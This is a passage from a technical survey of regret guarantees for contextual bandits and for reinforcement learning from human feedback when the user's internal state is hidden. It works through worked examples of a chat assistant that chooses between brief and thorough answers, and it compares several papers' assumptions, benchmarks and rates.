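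Suppose the messages reveal almost nothing about the user's state, so the belief stays near 0.5. The assistant repeats a style that has just pleased the user and switches after a failure. It therefore shows the style that the user wanted one round ago, which is still right 90% of the time. When the assistant shows a brief answer, the user is hurried with probability 0.9, although the belief is still near 0.5. A regression on belief-weighted features would estimate an average reward of 0.9 for each style, but the correct value is 0.5.

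Li and Stoltz emphasize that the probability of a state given the contexts and the chosen action generally differs from its probability given the contexts alone. The action depends on earlier rewards, which depend on earlier states.

Repairing the proof requires choosing a record of what counts as known in each round. The record should determine the action and imply, for each state, a probability that the learner can estimate.

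The full record of contexts, actions and rewards meets the first requirement. But the probability of each state then depends on the actions the learner took under its strategy and on every reward that followed. To compute this probability, the learner has to update on each reward with Bayes' rule. That is manageable when rewards are only 0 or 1, but Li and Stoltz expect a general and efficient method for continuous rewards to be hard to find. The learner would also have to use estimated reward weights in this computation, and those estimates come from the same adaptive data.

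A record of contexts alone meets the second requirement, because established methods for hidden Markov models can estimate the belief and the learner's actions do not affect the contexts. But this record does not determine the action, because the learner also used past rewards to choose it. In the example, someone who knew every message still could not tell whether the assistant was about to give a brief answer.

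### Why the residual is not a martingale difference

The errors in the state-dependent model have two parts. One is the noise η_t, which causes no trouble, because it is a martingale difference even if the record includes all the hidden states. The other is the gap between the average reward in the actual state and the average reward that the belief predicts:

d_t = φ(a_t, x_t)ᵀ( θ_{h_t} − Σ_h b_t(h)θ_h ).

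When the answer is brief and the belief is 1/2, this residual is +0.5 if the user is hurried and −0.5 if the user is relaxed.

A martingale difference must have an expected value of zero given the record, and it must itself be on the record one round later. Suppose we put the residual on the record. Since it depends on the hidden state, this amounts to recording the state. The record in the next round then shows, for example, that the user was hurried a moment ago, and a brief answer has an expected residual of

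0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Now suppose the record omits the state. We can choose the record so that the expected residual is close to zero, but the residual itself can never be determined from the record, so residuals in different rounds can be correlated. Even if the assistant gave only brief answers, residuals in neighboring rounds would have a correlation of 0.8. The self-normalized bound in the standard proof requires martingale differences, which are always uncorrelated, so it does not apply.

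Dependence over time does not by itself make the proof fail. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) recovers the best known rates for linear bandits when the contexts follow a fully visible Markov chain. It does this by delaying the feedback, and it requires the chain to mix fast enough, meaning that its state soon depends very little on where it started. The learner can condition on a visible state, so the state does not leave the kind of residual that a persistent hidden type does.

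### Freezing the estimates

Li and Stoltz solve the problem by limiting how quickly rewards can influence actions. Their algorithm divides the T rounds into stages of ℓ rounds each. In every round, it does the following:

1. It observes the context and updates its belief, using contexts only.
2. It predicts each action's reward from this belief and from reward weights that it computed at the end of the previous stage.
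3. It adds a confidence bonus to each prediction and picks the action with the highest total.
4. It stores the reward without acting on it.

At the end of the stage, the algorithm refits the reward weights by ridge regression on all the data so far, with belief-weighted features.

The proof uses a record between the two extremes, which contains all contexts so far and the reward weights from completed stages. This record determines the action. It also contains some information about hidden states, because the old weights summarize old rewards, but that information concerns the state before the current stage began. If the hidden state's dependence on its past fades quickly, then after a few rounds this information no longer helps predict the current state.

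The forgetting condition makes this precise. It requires a constant γ below 1 such that, for any two states h and h′ in round s and any later round t,

Σ_j | P(h_t = j | h_s = h, contexts) − P(h_t = j | h_s = h′, contexts) | ≤ 2γ^(t−s),

where the contexts are those observed after round s. In other words, two observers who disagree about an old state but see the same later contexts soon agree about the current state. The condition holds, for example, if there are finitely many possible contexts, every context can occur in every state, and every state can follow every other.

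In the running example, if the messages carry no information, γ is 0.8. The influence of an old state falls to 11% after 10 rounds and to 0.1% after 30. The difference between the context-only belief and the belief under the intermediate record, added up over a stage, is at most 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 8 here, however long the stage lasts.

The residuals are still not martingale differences, so Li and Stoltz follow Nelson and colleagues and bound the expected square of their sum. Expanding the square gives a product of residuals for every pair of rounds, and forgetting makes most of these products nearly zero on average. If the assistant gives only brief answers for 10,000 rounds, the sum of the residuals has a standard deviation of 150, compared with 50 for independent residuals of the same size. Persistence therefore triples the typical error but leaves it far below 10,000.

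Markov's inequality turns this average into a guarantee, because a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Applied to the squared sum, it keeps the sum below 150/√δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This limit is 671 for a 5% risk of failure and 4,743 for a 0.1% risk. If the sum followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the limits would be only 294 and 494. Markov's limit is therefore much looser when the risk is small, and the proof needs a small risk of failure in every stage.

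### The price of the repair

With this algorithm, regret is of order T^(7/8), up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that

- average rewards, features and weights are bounded,
- the noise has bounded variance,
- the forgetting condition holds,
- the total error in the beliefs over T rounds is of order √T, and
- the learner knows T in advance.

For the belief-dependent model, Li and Stoltz prove a bound of order T^(3/4). This result doesn't require stages or forgetting, but it assumes sub-Gaussian noise. In both cases, the benchmark is the action with the highest expected reward given the contexts, computed with knowledge of the hidden Markov model and all the reward weights.

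The table compares these rates with two others, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Regret | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Average per round | Rounds until the average is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| T^(3/4) | 31,623 | 0.03 | 100 million |
| T^(7/8) | 177,828 | 0.18 | 10 quadrillion |

All four rates are sublinear, but halving the average loss takes 4 times as many rounds at the √T rate, 16 times as many at T^(3/4), and 256 times as many at T^(7/8).

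The T^(3/4) rate arises entirely because the learner has to estimate the beliefs. Errors in the beliefs are errors in the regression's features, and they can accumulate. A larger ridge penalty λ reduces their effect but biases the weights toward zero. The best compromise is λ = √T, which multiplies the usual √T rate by T^(1/4).

Rewards that depend on the state worsen the guarantee by another factor of T^(1/8), mostly because of the stages. At the start of each stage, the learner adopts new weights that summarize all earlier rewards, so the residuals in the first few rounds can be correlated with those of every earlier round. Longer stages make these early rounds less frequent, but the learner then has to act on older estimates. Li and Stoltz set both the stage length and the penalty to T^(3/4). With a million rounds, each stage lasts 31,623 rounds, and the learner updates its reward weights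 only about 31 times.

The omitted constants also matter. For finitely many contexts, Li and Stoltz satisfy the requirement on beliefs with a spectral method, which recovers the hidden Markov model from how often pairs and triples of contexts occur in consecutive rounds. The method requires contexts that distinguish the states, an invertible transition matrix, and a positive probability for every transition. The algorithm can number the states differently each time it refits the model, so it also matches new states to old ones by comparing their distributions of contexts.

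The accuracy guarantee for this method applies only after a starting time that depends on the model. To give the learner a bonus it can compute without knowing the model's constants, Li and Stoltz replace those constants with log t, which eventually exceeds them. If ε is the smallest transition probability, the starting time is at least

exp( 4√2 (1 − ε)/ε² ).

In the running example, where ε is 0.1, the starting time is about 10²²¹ rounds. If users switched state 40% of the time, it would still be more than a billion. The regret bound includes the starting time, so in either case it gives no useful limit on regret over a million rounds. Earlier work estimated the constants or tuned them by hand, which is more practical but weakens the guarantee.

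The algorithm may perform much better than its bound. Li and Stoltz simulated a bank that decides whether to call a client, send an email or do nothing. They based the clients on a public data set about credit card defaults and added two hidden economic states, inflation and recession. Over 100 runs, regret grew linearly for a standard linear bandit algorithm that ignored the hidden states. It grew sublinearly for the new algorithm, both with stages of 37 rounds and with updates in every round. The simulation supports using beliefs, but it doesn't show that stages are necessary, since the version without them also did well.

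No lower bound matches these rates. Li and Stoltz leave open whether estimating beliefs must lead to T^(3/4) regret even in the belief-dependent model, and whether a better argument could reduce T^(7/8) to T^(3/4). They name the stages and Markov's inequality as the two places to look for an improvement.

### Rates against different benchmarks

Other analyses of hidden Markov states report faster rates, but they compare the learner with different policies. The most demanding benchmark is a policy that is given the hidden state in every round. *Regime Switching Bandits* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) explains why regret against this benchmark must be linear when the state keeps changing at a constant rate. The learner cannot predict a switch, so each switch adds to its regret, and the number of switches grows in proportion to T. In the running example, the state changes in 10% of rounds,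 so even an assistant that was always given the previous state would have a regret of about 100,000 over a million rounds.

Zhou and colleagues use a weaker but still strong benchmark. It is given the transition probabilities and each action's average reward in each state, and it computes a belief about the current state from its own past actions and rewards. Their setting has no contexts. Their algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In the binary-reward case they analyze, they assume that the transition matrix is invertible and has only positive entries, and that no state's average rewards are a weighted combination of the other states' average rewards.

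Their algorithm avoids the bias from adaptive choices by setting aside phases in which it picks actions at random. Past rewards then don't influence the next action, so the data follow an ordinary hidden Markov model, which the learner can estimate with a spectral method. Between these phases, it acts on a belief that uses all past rewards. Choosing at random for n rounds loses about n in reward and leaves an estimation error of about 1/√n, which leads to a further loss of about T/√n over the remaining rounds. The two losses are equal at about n = T^(2/3), or 10,000 random choices in a million rounds.

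*Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2026) also uses random exploration, in a setting where the hidden state responds to the learner's actions. Users of a real assistant would notice periods of random exploration, because they would sometimes get a style the assistant had good reason to think they disliked.

Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar obtained regret of order √T in *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs Using Spectral Methods* (2016), but they measured it against the best memoryless policy, which acts only on the current observation. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a policy generally earns less reward than their own benchmark, by an amount proportional to T.

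Nelson and colleagues also have a √T bound, for belief-dependent rewards. According to Li and Stoltz, that analysis assumes the hidden Markov model is known and bounds only expected regret. It also requires the data to cover all directions of feature space, and its constants depend heavily on the gaps between the actions' rewards.

| Analysis | Rewards depend on | Benchmark acts on | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
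| Azizzadenesheli and colleagues | Hidden state | Current observation | √T |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hidden state | All its past actions and rewards | T^(2/3) |
| Nelson and colleagues | Belief, with a known model | All contexts so far | √T, in expectation |
| Li and Stoltz | Belief, with an estimated model | All contexts so far | T^(3/4) |
| Li and Stoltz | Hidden state and context | All contexts so far | T^(7/8) |

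The choice of benchmark can matter more than the regret rate. If messages carry almost no information about whether a user is hurried, a context-only benchmark, which acts only on messages, averages about 0.5 per round, while a policy that repeats whatever has just pleased the user averages 0.9. Over a million rounds, the difference is about 400,000, more than twice the T^(7/8) term. An assistant could therefore have no regret against the context-only benchmark and still miss most of what it could have learned from users' reactions. The staged algorithm probably misses this information because it never uses a rating to judge the user's current state.

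Li and Stoltz defend the context-only benchmark by arguing that a belief based on rewards is an unnatural standard because it depends on the learner's own strategy. This argument does not seem to apply to Zhou and colleagues' definition of regret, which compares the learner with the long-run average reward of the best policy, and that policy collects its own rewards. The stronger argument for a context-only benchmark is practical, because nobody has a general and efficient way to update beliefs on continuous rewards.

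Jin and colleagues take a more direct approach and use recent feedback as a clue to the hidden state. One of their algorithms gives a standard linear bandit algorithm the last action and its reward as context. In the running example, this pair identifies the state the user was just in, but in other problems it can be ambiguous. Suppose the first action has an average reward of 0.4 in two states, while the second has 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other. A reward of 0.4 from the first action then doesn't show which action is better. Other versions of the algorithm therefore try several actions in quick succession, so that the combination of rewards identifies the state.

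Regret against a benchmark that knows the state can be divided into the loss from having only clues about the state and the loss from learning how to use them. More data can reduce only the second part. In simulations, the methods had lower regret than standard algorithms when the clues distinguished the states and stayed up to date. They did poorly when the states gave similar rewards, when the noise was high, or when the state changed partway through a series of trials.

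### Belief errors in learning from comparisons

These bandit results all use numerical rewards. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyze how errors in beliefs affect a reward model fitted to comparisons. A person compares two recorded interactions, each with a fixed number of steps. The learner cannot see the hidden state, so it averages each step's features over its belief and adds up these averages for each interaction. The fitted model then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the person's choice from the difference between the two totals.

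Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the labels follow this formula when the beliefs come from the true model of the hidden state. As in the belief-dependent bandit, the person's choice therefore depends on what the observations imply about the state, not on the state itself. The learner has only an estimated model, so its beliefs and the features computed from them are slightly wrong.

If ε_b is the average error in the beliefs, the error in the reward weights is at most the sum of two parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons N and shrinks like 1/√N. The second is of order √ε_b, and collecting more comparisons does not directly reduce it. For example, with a belief error of 0.01, the second part is of order 0.1, and halving it would require reducing the belief error to 0.0025. Ignoring constants, the first part matches the second once N reaches about 1/ε_b, which is 100 in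 this case. After that, the bound improves mainly through a better model of the hidden state.

Both parts also contain the curvature constant from the regret bounds for comparisons. This constant is about 22,000 if the total rewards of two interactions can differ by up to 10.

The result also needs the hidden state to forget quickly. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from two different current states, and let κ_Φ be the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations in two different states. Both are 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Zolnouri and Cayci require

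(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

For the hurried and relaxed user, κ_P is 0.2, so κ_Φ must be above 0.917. The condition therefore holds only if messages from hurried and relaxed users look nearly the same and so provide little evidence about the state. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that it can be too strict when states change slowly.

Zolnouri and Cayci's theorem covers comparisons, but only for a fixed log of past interactions, where the true and estimated models are applied to the same sequence of actions. They leave open what happens when the learner's errors change what it does next. Li and Stoltz cover that feedback loop, but without comparisons. Combining the two results would take a new proof, because choosing responses adaptively could bias the labels as well as the beliefs.

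### When the state never changes

A hidden type that never changes violates the forgetting condition. Two observers who start out certain of different types never come to agree, so the sum in the condition stays at 2 and no γ below 1 works. Zolnouri and Cayci's condition also fails, because κ_P is zero.

The bounds deteriorate well before that point. Suppose there are two states, each switches to the other with probability p in each round, and the contexts carry no information. Then γ is 1 − 2p, and the limit on the total gap between beliefs in a stage is about 1/p. With a switch every 1,000 rounds on average, the limit is about 1,000, which is small compared with a stage of 31,623 rounds. With a switch every 100,000 rounds on average, it is about 100,000, but the total gap in a stage of 31,623 rounds can never exceed 63,246, so the limit adds no restriction. The old reward weights may then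 still contain information about the user's current type.

When users with fixed types arrive one after another, the developer can treat each arrival as a stage boundary. If the assistant updates its reward weights only between users and ignores a user's ratings until that user has left, the weights are independent of the next user's type, so the bias disappears. In the two-round example, the assistant would show A to everyone twice and correctly find that it pleases 50% of them. But half the users would get an answer they dislike in both rounds, whereas the adaptive assistant corrected its mistake after one round.

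Ignoring the ratings in this way protects the estimate of the population average, which helps the assistant choose its first answer to a new user. But for a user who stays, the assistant needs to use each rating as evidence of that user's type. *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong et al.) takes this approach.

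## What can be guaranteed when feedback depends on a changing internal state?

In a conversation, the assistant's answers often change the user's internal state, unlike in the bandit problems with hidden Markov states. Kausik and colleagues prove regret of order √T for this case, with a learner that never observes the state. The state can depend on the entire conversation so far, and the effects of earlier events need not fade. However, their theorems assume that the visible history determines the state exactly.

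### From a hidden state to a reward for each history

The learner runs T episodes, such as chat sessions with different users, and each episode has H steps. Step h works as follows:

1. The learner observes a state s_h, such as the user's latest message, and chooses an action a_h.
2. The user's internal state u_h takes a random value, whose distribution can depend on the whole episode so far, including earlier internal states.
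3. The user receives a reward r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h), which the learner does not see.
4. At p of the H steps, the user gives feedback. A rating is 1 or 0, with an average of σ_h(r_h), where σ_h is a curve such as the logistic function. For comparisons, the learner runs two episodes side by side, and the average is σ_h of the difference between their rewards at that step.

Only the rewards at the p feedback steps count toward the total. The next visible state depends only on the current visible state and action, but the internal state does not have to follow any such rule.

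A policy chooses each action from the visible history, meaning the states and actions so far in the episode. It does not use the episode's ratings, which the learner uses afterwards to pick the next episode's policy. The benchmark is the best policy of this kind, so it does not react to ratings within an episode either.

Nobody can learn how the internal state moves from step to step, because nobody observes it. The first lemma in the paper makes this unnecessary. Write τ_h for the visible history up to and including step h. For every policy of this kind,

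expected total reward = E[ Σ_h f_h(τ_h) ], with f_h(τ_h) = E[ r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h) given τ_h ],

where the sum runs over the feedback steps. The proof averages first over the internal states that could accompany each visible history, and then over the histories. This works because the policy has no information about the internal state beyond the visible history.

For example, suppose a thorough first answer leaves 30% of users absorbed in the subject and 70% slightly tired of it. A second thorough answer is worth 4 to an absorbed user and −1 to a tired one, while a brief answer is worth 0 to both. The assistant cannot see which users are absorbed, but it needs only the average value of a second thorough answer, which is 0.5, the same as in the 30/70 population. Because 0.5 is greater than 0, the best policy gives a second thorough answer. The lemma holds whether the internal state is random,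 as here, or fixed by the history, but the learning results are more restrictive.

### Learning the rewards and the transitions

For learning from feedback, Kausik and colleagues assume that the internal state is a deterministic function of the visible history. The learner need not know this function, the rewards or the visible transitions, but for each it must have a class of candidates that contains the true one. They also assume that rewards lie between −B and B, and that the slope of σ_h never falls to zero on that range.

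Under these assumptions, two users with the same visible history have the same internal state. Their ratings average exactly σ_h(f_h(τ_h)), so all three conditions of the standard proof hold when whole histories replace single responses.

Their main algorithm, POR-UCRL, adapts an older optimistic method called UCRL. Before each episode, it takes four steps:

1. For each feedback step h, it fits a reward function by least squares, comparing σ_h(f_h(τ_h)) with the ratings from past episodes.
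2. It keeps every reward function whose predictions for the past histories are close to those of the best fit.
3. It estimates the visible transitions by counting how often each state followed each state and action. It keeps every transition rule close to these frequencies, and the allowed gap shrinks as the counts grow.
4. It searches over all policies, all remaining reward functions and all remaining transition rules for the combination with the highest predicted total reward, and runs that policy.

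With S visible states and A actions, regret is with high probability of order

( pS√(HA) + Σ_h √(d_E,h × d_C,h) ) × √T,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here d_E,h is the eluder dimension of the reward functions at feedback step h, and d_C,h is their log covering number.

The first term is the regret from learning the visible transitions. It includes a factor of p because a mistake about the next state can affect the rewards at every feedback step. With ten states, ten actions, six steps and one rating at the end, the term is about 77√T, or 77,000 over a million episodes.

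A simpler approach would treat the whole history as the state and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The number of states would then be about (SA)^H, or 10¹² in this example, and the same formula would give about 8 × 10¹⁵ over a million episodes. This approach is wasteful because it estimates the next message separately after every possible history, although the next message depends only on the latest state and action. POR-UCRL uses histories for the rewards, which depend on them, and single states for the transitions.

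The second term is the regret from having to learn the rewards. It can still be exponential in the session length, depending on what the developer knows about the internal state. Suppose a session has 20 answers, each brief or thorough, with a rating after every one. If the user's fatigue depends only on the number of thorough answers so far, the reward function has 2h unknown values at step h, or 420 over the session. The term is then of order 420,000 over a million sessions, or 0.42 per session. If any sequence of styles could produce its own internal state, there are about 2.1 million unknown values and the term is about 2 billion, far more than the 20 million the learner could lose at most with rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards are linear in d known features of the history and the only rating comes at the end, the second term is of order d√T, and the full bound improves on an earlier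 result for that case.

Two details limit what the formula guarantees for a chatbot. Its constants include the curvature constant for σ_h, which multiplies the reward term and can be very large. In the paper's language-model example, an action is a token and the state is the text so far, so the state contains the whole history and S is the number of possible texts. The size of S doesn't weaken the bound while the model is writing, because adding a token has a known result, and for known transitions the first term shrinks to order Bp√T. When users reply during an episode, the transitions are unknown again. Kausik and colleagues extend the bound to this case by replacing S and A with complexity measures for a class of transition models.

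A second algorithm, POR-UCBVI, adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of searching over plausible models. The bonus has to be large enough for every policy at once, and there are about A^((SA)^H) policies that use the history, or 10 to the power 10¹² in the example. A direct argument would pay for the logarithm of that number. The proof instead makes the bonus valid for every history. There are only (SA)^H histories, and the logarithm of this number is 28. The resulting regret is of order

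( p(H√(SA) + S√(HA)) + Σ_h √(d_E,h(d_C,h + H)) ) × √T.

Covering all histories adds the extra H to the second term, but it also makes the bonuses easy to compute for some classes, including linear rewards.

### What a policy without memory loses

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually searches for a policy that depends only on the current state and perhaps the step number. Kausik and colleagues give an example where every such policy loses at least 1/4 per episode.

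In a chat version of their example, the user's first message never contains a complaint about length, and each later message contains one with probability 1/2, whatever the assistant does. The user is satisfied with the session, giving a reward of 1, if the assistant gives thorough answers until the first complaint and brief answers from then on. Otherwise the reward is 0. A policy that keeps track of whether the user has complained can earn 1 every time.

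A policy without memory cannot always answer the third message correctly. If the message contains a complaint, a brief answer is right. If it does not, the user may have complained in the second message or not at all, and these cases call for opposite answers. Each case has probability 1/4, so any choice is wrong in a quarter of all sessions. The best policy without memory answers the first message thoroughly, the second thoroughly unless it contains a complaint, and everything else briefly. It fails only when neither the second nor the third message contains a complaint, so it earns exactly 3/4.

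The loss is 250,000 over a million sessions. More data cannot reduce it, because the policy lacks the information to tell the cases apart. POR-UCRL, by contrast, has regret of order √T on this problem.

Here the assistant would need only the latest message and its own previous answer, since a brief previous answer means that the user has already complained. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) studies this kind of finite memory for neural networks, in problems where the environment's own state is hidden. It treats a limited window of history as if it were the state. The proof is difficult because the real process does not follow the transition rule of this simplified problem. A user who remembers a complaint from the start of a long session is a hard case for any fixed window, unless the assistant's later answers still reflect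 the complaint.

### What intermediate feedback buys

Kausik and colleagues use a combination lock as a toy model of tasks such as writing a proof with feedback on its correctness. The lock has H digits with A options for each, and the learner enters a full code in every episode. After each digit, the lock clicks with probability q if all the digits so far are correct, and otherwise stays silent. Each click is a reward of 1. The internal state is the sequence entered so far.

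A six-digit lock with ten options per digit has a million possible codes. If the lock can click only after the last digit, an attempt with no click provides almost no information about the other codes. The paper gives regret of order √(A^H T) for this case, where A = 10 and H = 6, and states that no algorithm can do better. Over T = 1,000,000 episodes, this is √(10⁶ × 10⁶) = 1,000,000, or one per episode. The guarantee is vacuous here because the learner can't lose more than one click per episode.

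The lower bound comes from bandit problems with A^H separate options, and it is too high for this lock in very long runs. Wrong codes never produce a click, so the first click identifies the right code. A learner that tries the codes in turn therefore has an expected loss of less than A^H, however many episodes follow. The √(A^H T) rate fits a lock whose wrong codes also click, only slightly less often than the right one. In both cases, the loss grows exponentially with the number of digits. When q is 1, a learner that tries the codes in turn still loses about 500,000 on average over the first million episodes.

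With feedback after every digit, the learner can find the first digit before working on the second. If q is 1, it needs at most 60 episodes.

POR-UCRL's guarantee does not reflect this saving because the algorithm learns the reward function for each digit separately. At digit h there are A^h possible sequences, and each attempt without a click rules out one. The eluder dimension is therefore at least A^h, even if earlier clicks have revealed the first h − 1 digits.

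An existing algorithm, GOLF, links the steps by learning a value function, which predicts the total reward from the current step onward for each history and action. The prediction at one step should equal the immediate reward plus the best prediction for the next step, and any difference is called the Bellman error. GOLF keeps value functions with small errors on past data and follows the most optimistic one. The standard measure of how long this can take, the Bellman-eluder dimension, is still at least A^H − 2 = 999,998 for the lock.

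Kausik and colleagues define a history-aware version of the measure that counts surprises at step h only among value functions whose average Bellman errors at all earlier steps are at most α. In the lock, each candidate value function corresponds to a code. A code whose first wrong digit is the second one has a Bellman error of q at that digit. With α below q, only candidates with the right first h − 1 digits remain at step h. They differ in at most A ways at the next digit, so the new dimension is A = 10. When the lock clicks only at the end, no errors appear at earlier steps, and the dimension remains at least 999,998.

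Regret for GOLF is then of order

pH √( history-aware dimension × log covering number × T ).

The theorem also requires a class of functions that can represent one step of look-ahead from any candidate. For the lock with feedback at each digit, p and H are both 6. If the log covering number is 14, roughly the logarithm of a million codes, the regret bound is about 430,000 after a million episodes. This is below the total available reward of 6 million when q is 1, so the guarantee is no longer vacuous, but it is still far above what a learner would lose by finding the digits one at a time. The formula omits a term that does not grow with T but scales like 1/α², so that term is large when clicks are faint.

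The paper recommends that developers use a single network for the value function at all steps, because separate networks would lose the connection between steps that makes the saving possible.

Several later papers help to separate the reasons why intermediate feedback matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each episode into m equal segments and collects one piece of feedback on each. With binary feedback, its upper and lower regret bounds both depend on

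exp( H r_max / (2m) ),

where r_max is the largest reward at a single step. For 20 steps with rewards up to 1, this factor is about 22,000 with one segment, 12 with four and 1.6 with twenty. If the learner instead observes the numerical sum of rewards in each segment, adding segments hardly helps. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same exponential dependence on segment length and traces it to the curvature of the logistic function, which is nearly flat at the large total rewards that a long segment can have.

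The lock's rewards are small and no curve distorts them, but it is still hard because the learner has to find one history among a million. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves an exponential gap between feedback on the final outcome and feedback at each step. Its algorithm learns efficiently from outcomes alone when the problem has low coverability, meaning one fixed mixture of data can cover everything that any policy might reach, and the paper extends this result to preferences. If we treat histories as states, the lock has very high coverability because each code leads to its own history.

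*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves √T regret for a learner that samples a value function from its current beliefs. The bound uses the ordinary Bellman-eluder dimension, so if it were applied to histories, it would also be exponential for the lock, with or without feedback at each digit.

### From ratings to comparisons

Kausik and colleagues prove that reducing comparisons to ratings always fails unless all policies are equally good. In this reduction, the learner treats a comparison of two episodes as a rating of a single, larger episode whose reward is the difference between the two episodes' rewards, then runs any algorithm for ratings on pairs of policies.

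An algorithm with low regret for ratings maximizes the reward it is given, which here is the first policy's advantage over the second. The largest advantage comes from pairing the best policy with the worst. For users who value brief answers at 1 and thorough ones at 0, the algorithm would learn to keep showing one brief answer and one thorough one. It would have almost no regret measured by the reward it is given, but its dueling regret would be 0.5 in every round.

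The paper's solution changes how the learner chooses the pair:

1. From past comparisons, the learner finds all models of rewards and transitions that remain plausible.
2. It keeps every policy that is optimal under at least one of these models.
3. Among pairs of these policies, it runs the one whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.

Step 2 removes any policy that the learner knows is worse than another, so the learner now has no reason to pair the first policy with a bad one.

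This bounds the regret of both displayed policies. For each such policy π, some plausible model ranks π at least as high as the true best policy π*. The true model is also plausible, and under it π is worse than π* by the regret of π. The plausible models therefore disagree about the difference between π* and π by at least that regret. Because π* is also a candidate, the learner could have compared it with π, but it chose the pair with the most disagreement, so the regret of π is at most the uncertainty about the displayed pair. The comparison helps reduce that uncertainty. GINOP's rule for pairs of single responses achieves the same result.

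The regret bound that follows depends on the eluder dimension of reward differences. For some classes of functions, this is more than nine times the eluder dimension of the rewards themselves at half the scale, although Kausik and colleagues state that it never is. Their claim would give comparisons the same regret rate as ratings, but its proof uses the inequality a² + b² ≤ 2(a + b)², which is false when a = 1 and b = −1.

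Suppose there are 1,000 responses and 1,000 candidate reward functions. Candidate i gives every response a reward of 10i, plus 1 extra for response i. Any two candidates differ by at least 9 on every response, so one accurate rating of any response identifies the right candidate, and the eluder dimension of the reward functions is at most 2. Comparing two responses cancels the shared reward of 10i, so the learner has to find the one slightly better response among 1,000. The eluder dimension of the reward differences is at least 998, so an upper bound of 18 does not hold.

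The reduction still holds as long as the bound uses the dimension for reward differences. If rewards are linear in d features, their differences are too, so comparisons and ratings have the same rate. For a general class, a good bound for ratings does not guarantee a good bound for comparisons.

### When the history does not determine the state

The deterministic assumption holds in the lock example and for a user who always tires after exactly three long answers. It excludes a hidden type that exists before the conversation starts, since two users of different types can have the same visible history. It also excludes the earlier example, where the same thorough answer absorbs some users and tires others.

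In a footnote, Kausik and colleagues call the assumption a simplification and write that the theory carries over word for word to random internal states, provided the reward is sub-Gaussian given the history. That condition limits how large the errors can be, but the proof also requires the errors to have the right mean, which they don't have with a logistic curve.

The step that fails is the one that builds the confidence set for rewards. It requires ratings with an average of σ(f(τ)), where f(τ) is the average reward after history τ. When the internal state is random, the average rating is instead

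E[ σ(r) given τ ], which generally differs from σ( E[ r given τ ] ).

In the example, 62% of users should rate a second thorough answer positively according to the proof, but the actual share is 48%, as in the 30/70 population. A brief answer has a reward of 0 for everyone and gets positive ratings from 50% of users.

If its class is flexible enough, POR-UCRL learns a reward of −0.07 for the thorough answer. As data accumulate, the confidence set shrinks around this value and eventually excludes the true average of 0.5. The optimism argument then no longer applies, because it requires the true model to be in the set. The learner settles on brief second answers and loses 0.5 per session against the paper's own benchmark, or 500,000 over a million sessions.

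The table shows whether each of the three conditions of the standard proof holds when every session has a new user and the fitted class contains the average reward.

| Internal state and feedback | Errors have mean zero given the record | Mean feedback fits the class | Benchmark uses the same mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the history, any feedback above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random, numerical ratings linear in reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
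| Random, binary ratings through a logistic curve | Yes | Only if the class is flexible enough | No |
| Random, comparisons through a logistic curve | Yes | Usually not | No |

The footnote is therefore right for ratings that are linear in reward. For binary ratings, the developer can restore the guarantee by defining the reward as the probability of a positive rating. The curve then no longer matters, and regret is of order √T even with random internal states. But this also changes the benchmark. In the example, the brief answer now ranks higher because it has a 50% chance of a positive rating, against 48% for the alternative.

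How much the assumption matters depends on how random the internal state is. Suppose the value of an answer varies across users with the same history, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A learner that fits a logistic curve to their ratings would estimate the answer's average reward as about 0.98. This error can change which answer the learner chooses only if another answer has nearly the same average reward, and the loss is then about 0.02 at most. But if that loss recurs in every session, regret grows linearly in T, with a small slope, and reaches 20,000 after a million sessions.

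Zolnouri and Cayci say their work differs from this framework because the environment's state is also hidden. But their labels depend on the belief about that state, so their result does not cover a person whose choice depends on the actual state.

Users who return for many sessions pose a further problem, even with linear ratings. In each episode, the framework draws the internal state anew from that episode's history, so a hidden type that persists across episodes violates the martingale condition.

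Within a single episode, the framework avoids this bias because its policies don't use the ratings until the episode ends. The benchmark doesn't use them either, which makes it weak when types are hidden. In the earlier two-round example, where half of all users like only A and half like only B, the best policy that ignores ratings pleases the user in an average of one round per session. An assistant that switches after a bad rating averages 1.5. Regret doesn't include this difference, which adds up to 500,000 rounds over a million sessions.

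The developer could include each rating in the next visible state so that policies can respond to it. But the next rating depends on the hidden type, and if ratings are noisy, the latest one does not reveal that type. Earlier ratings therefore still help predict the next one, which violates the assumption that visible transitions depend only on the current state and action. Storing every rating in the state would satisfy the assumption, but the number of states would grow exponentially with session length. A more compact state would contain only the assistant's belief about the user's type.

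## What does it cost to find out which type of user is present?

If a user stays for a session or comes back later, and the assistant already knows how each type of user responds, a few labels may be enough to identify this user's type. The assistant loses reward while it collects those labels.

### When the assistant already knows the types

Maillard and Mannor and Hong and colleagues both study this case. For each type, the learner has a reward table, which gives the distribution of rewards for every response. Its initial belief is how common each type is, and it updates the belief after every label by Bayes' rule:

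new belief in type z ∝ old belief in type z × probability of the label under type z.

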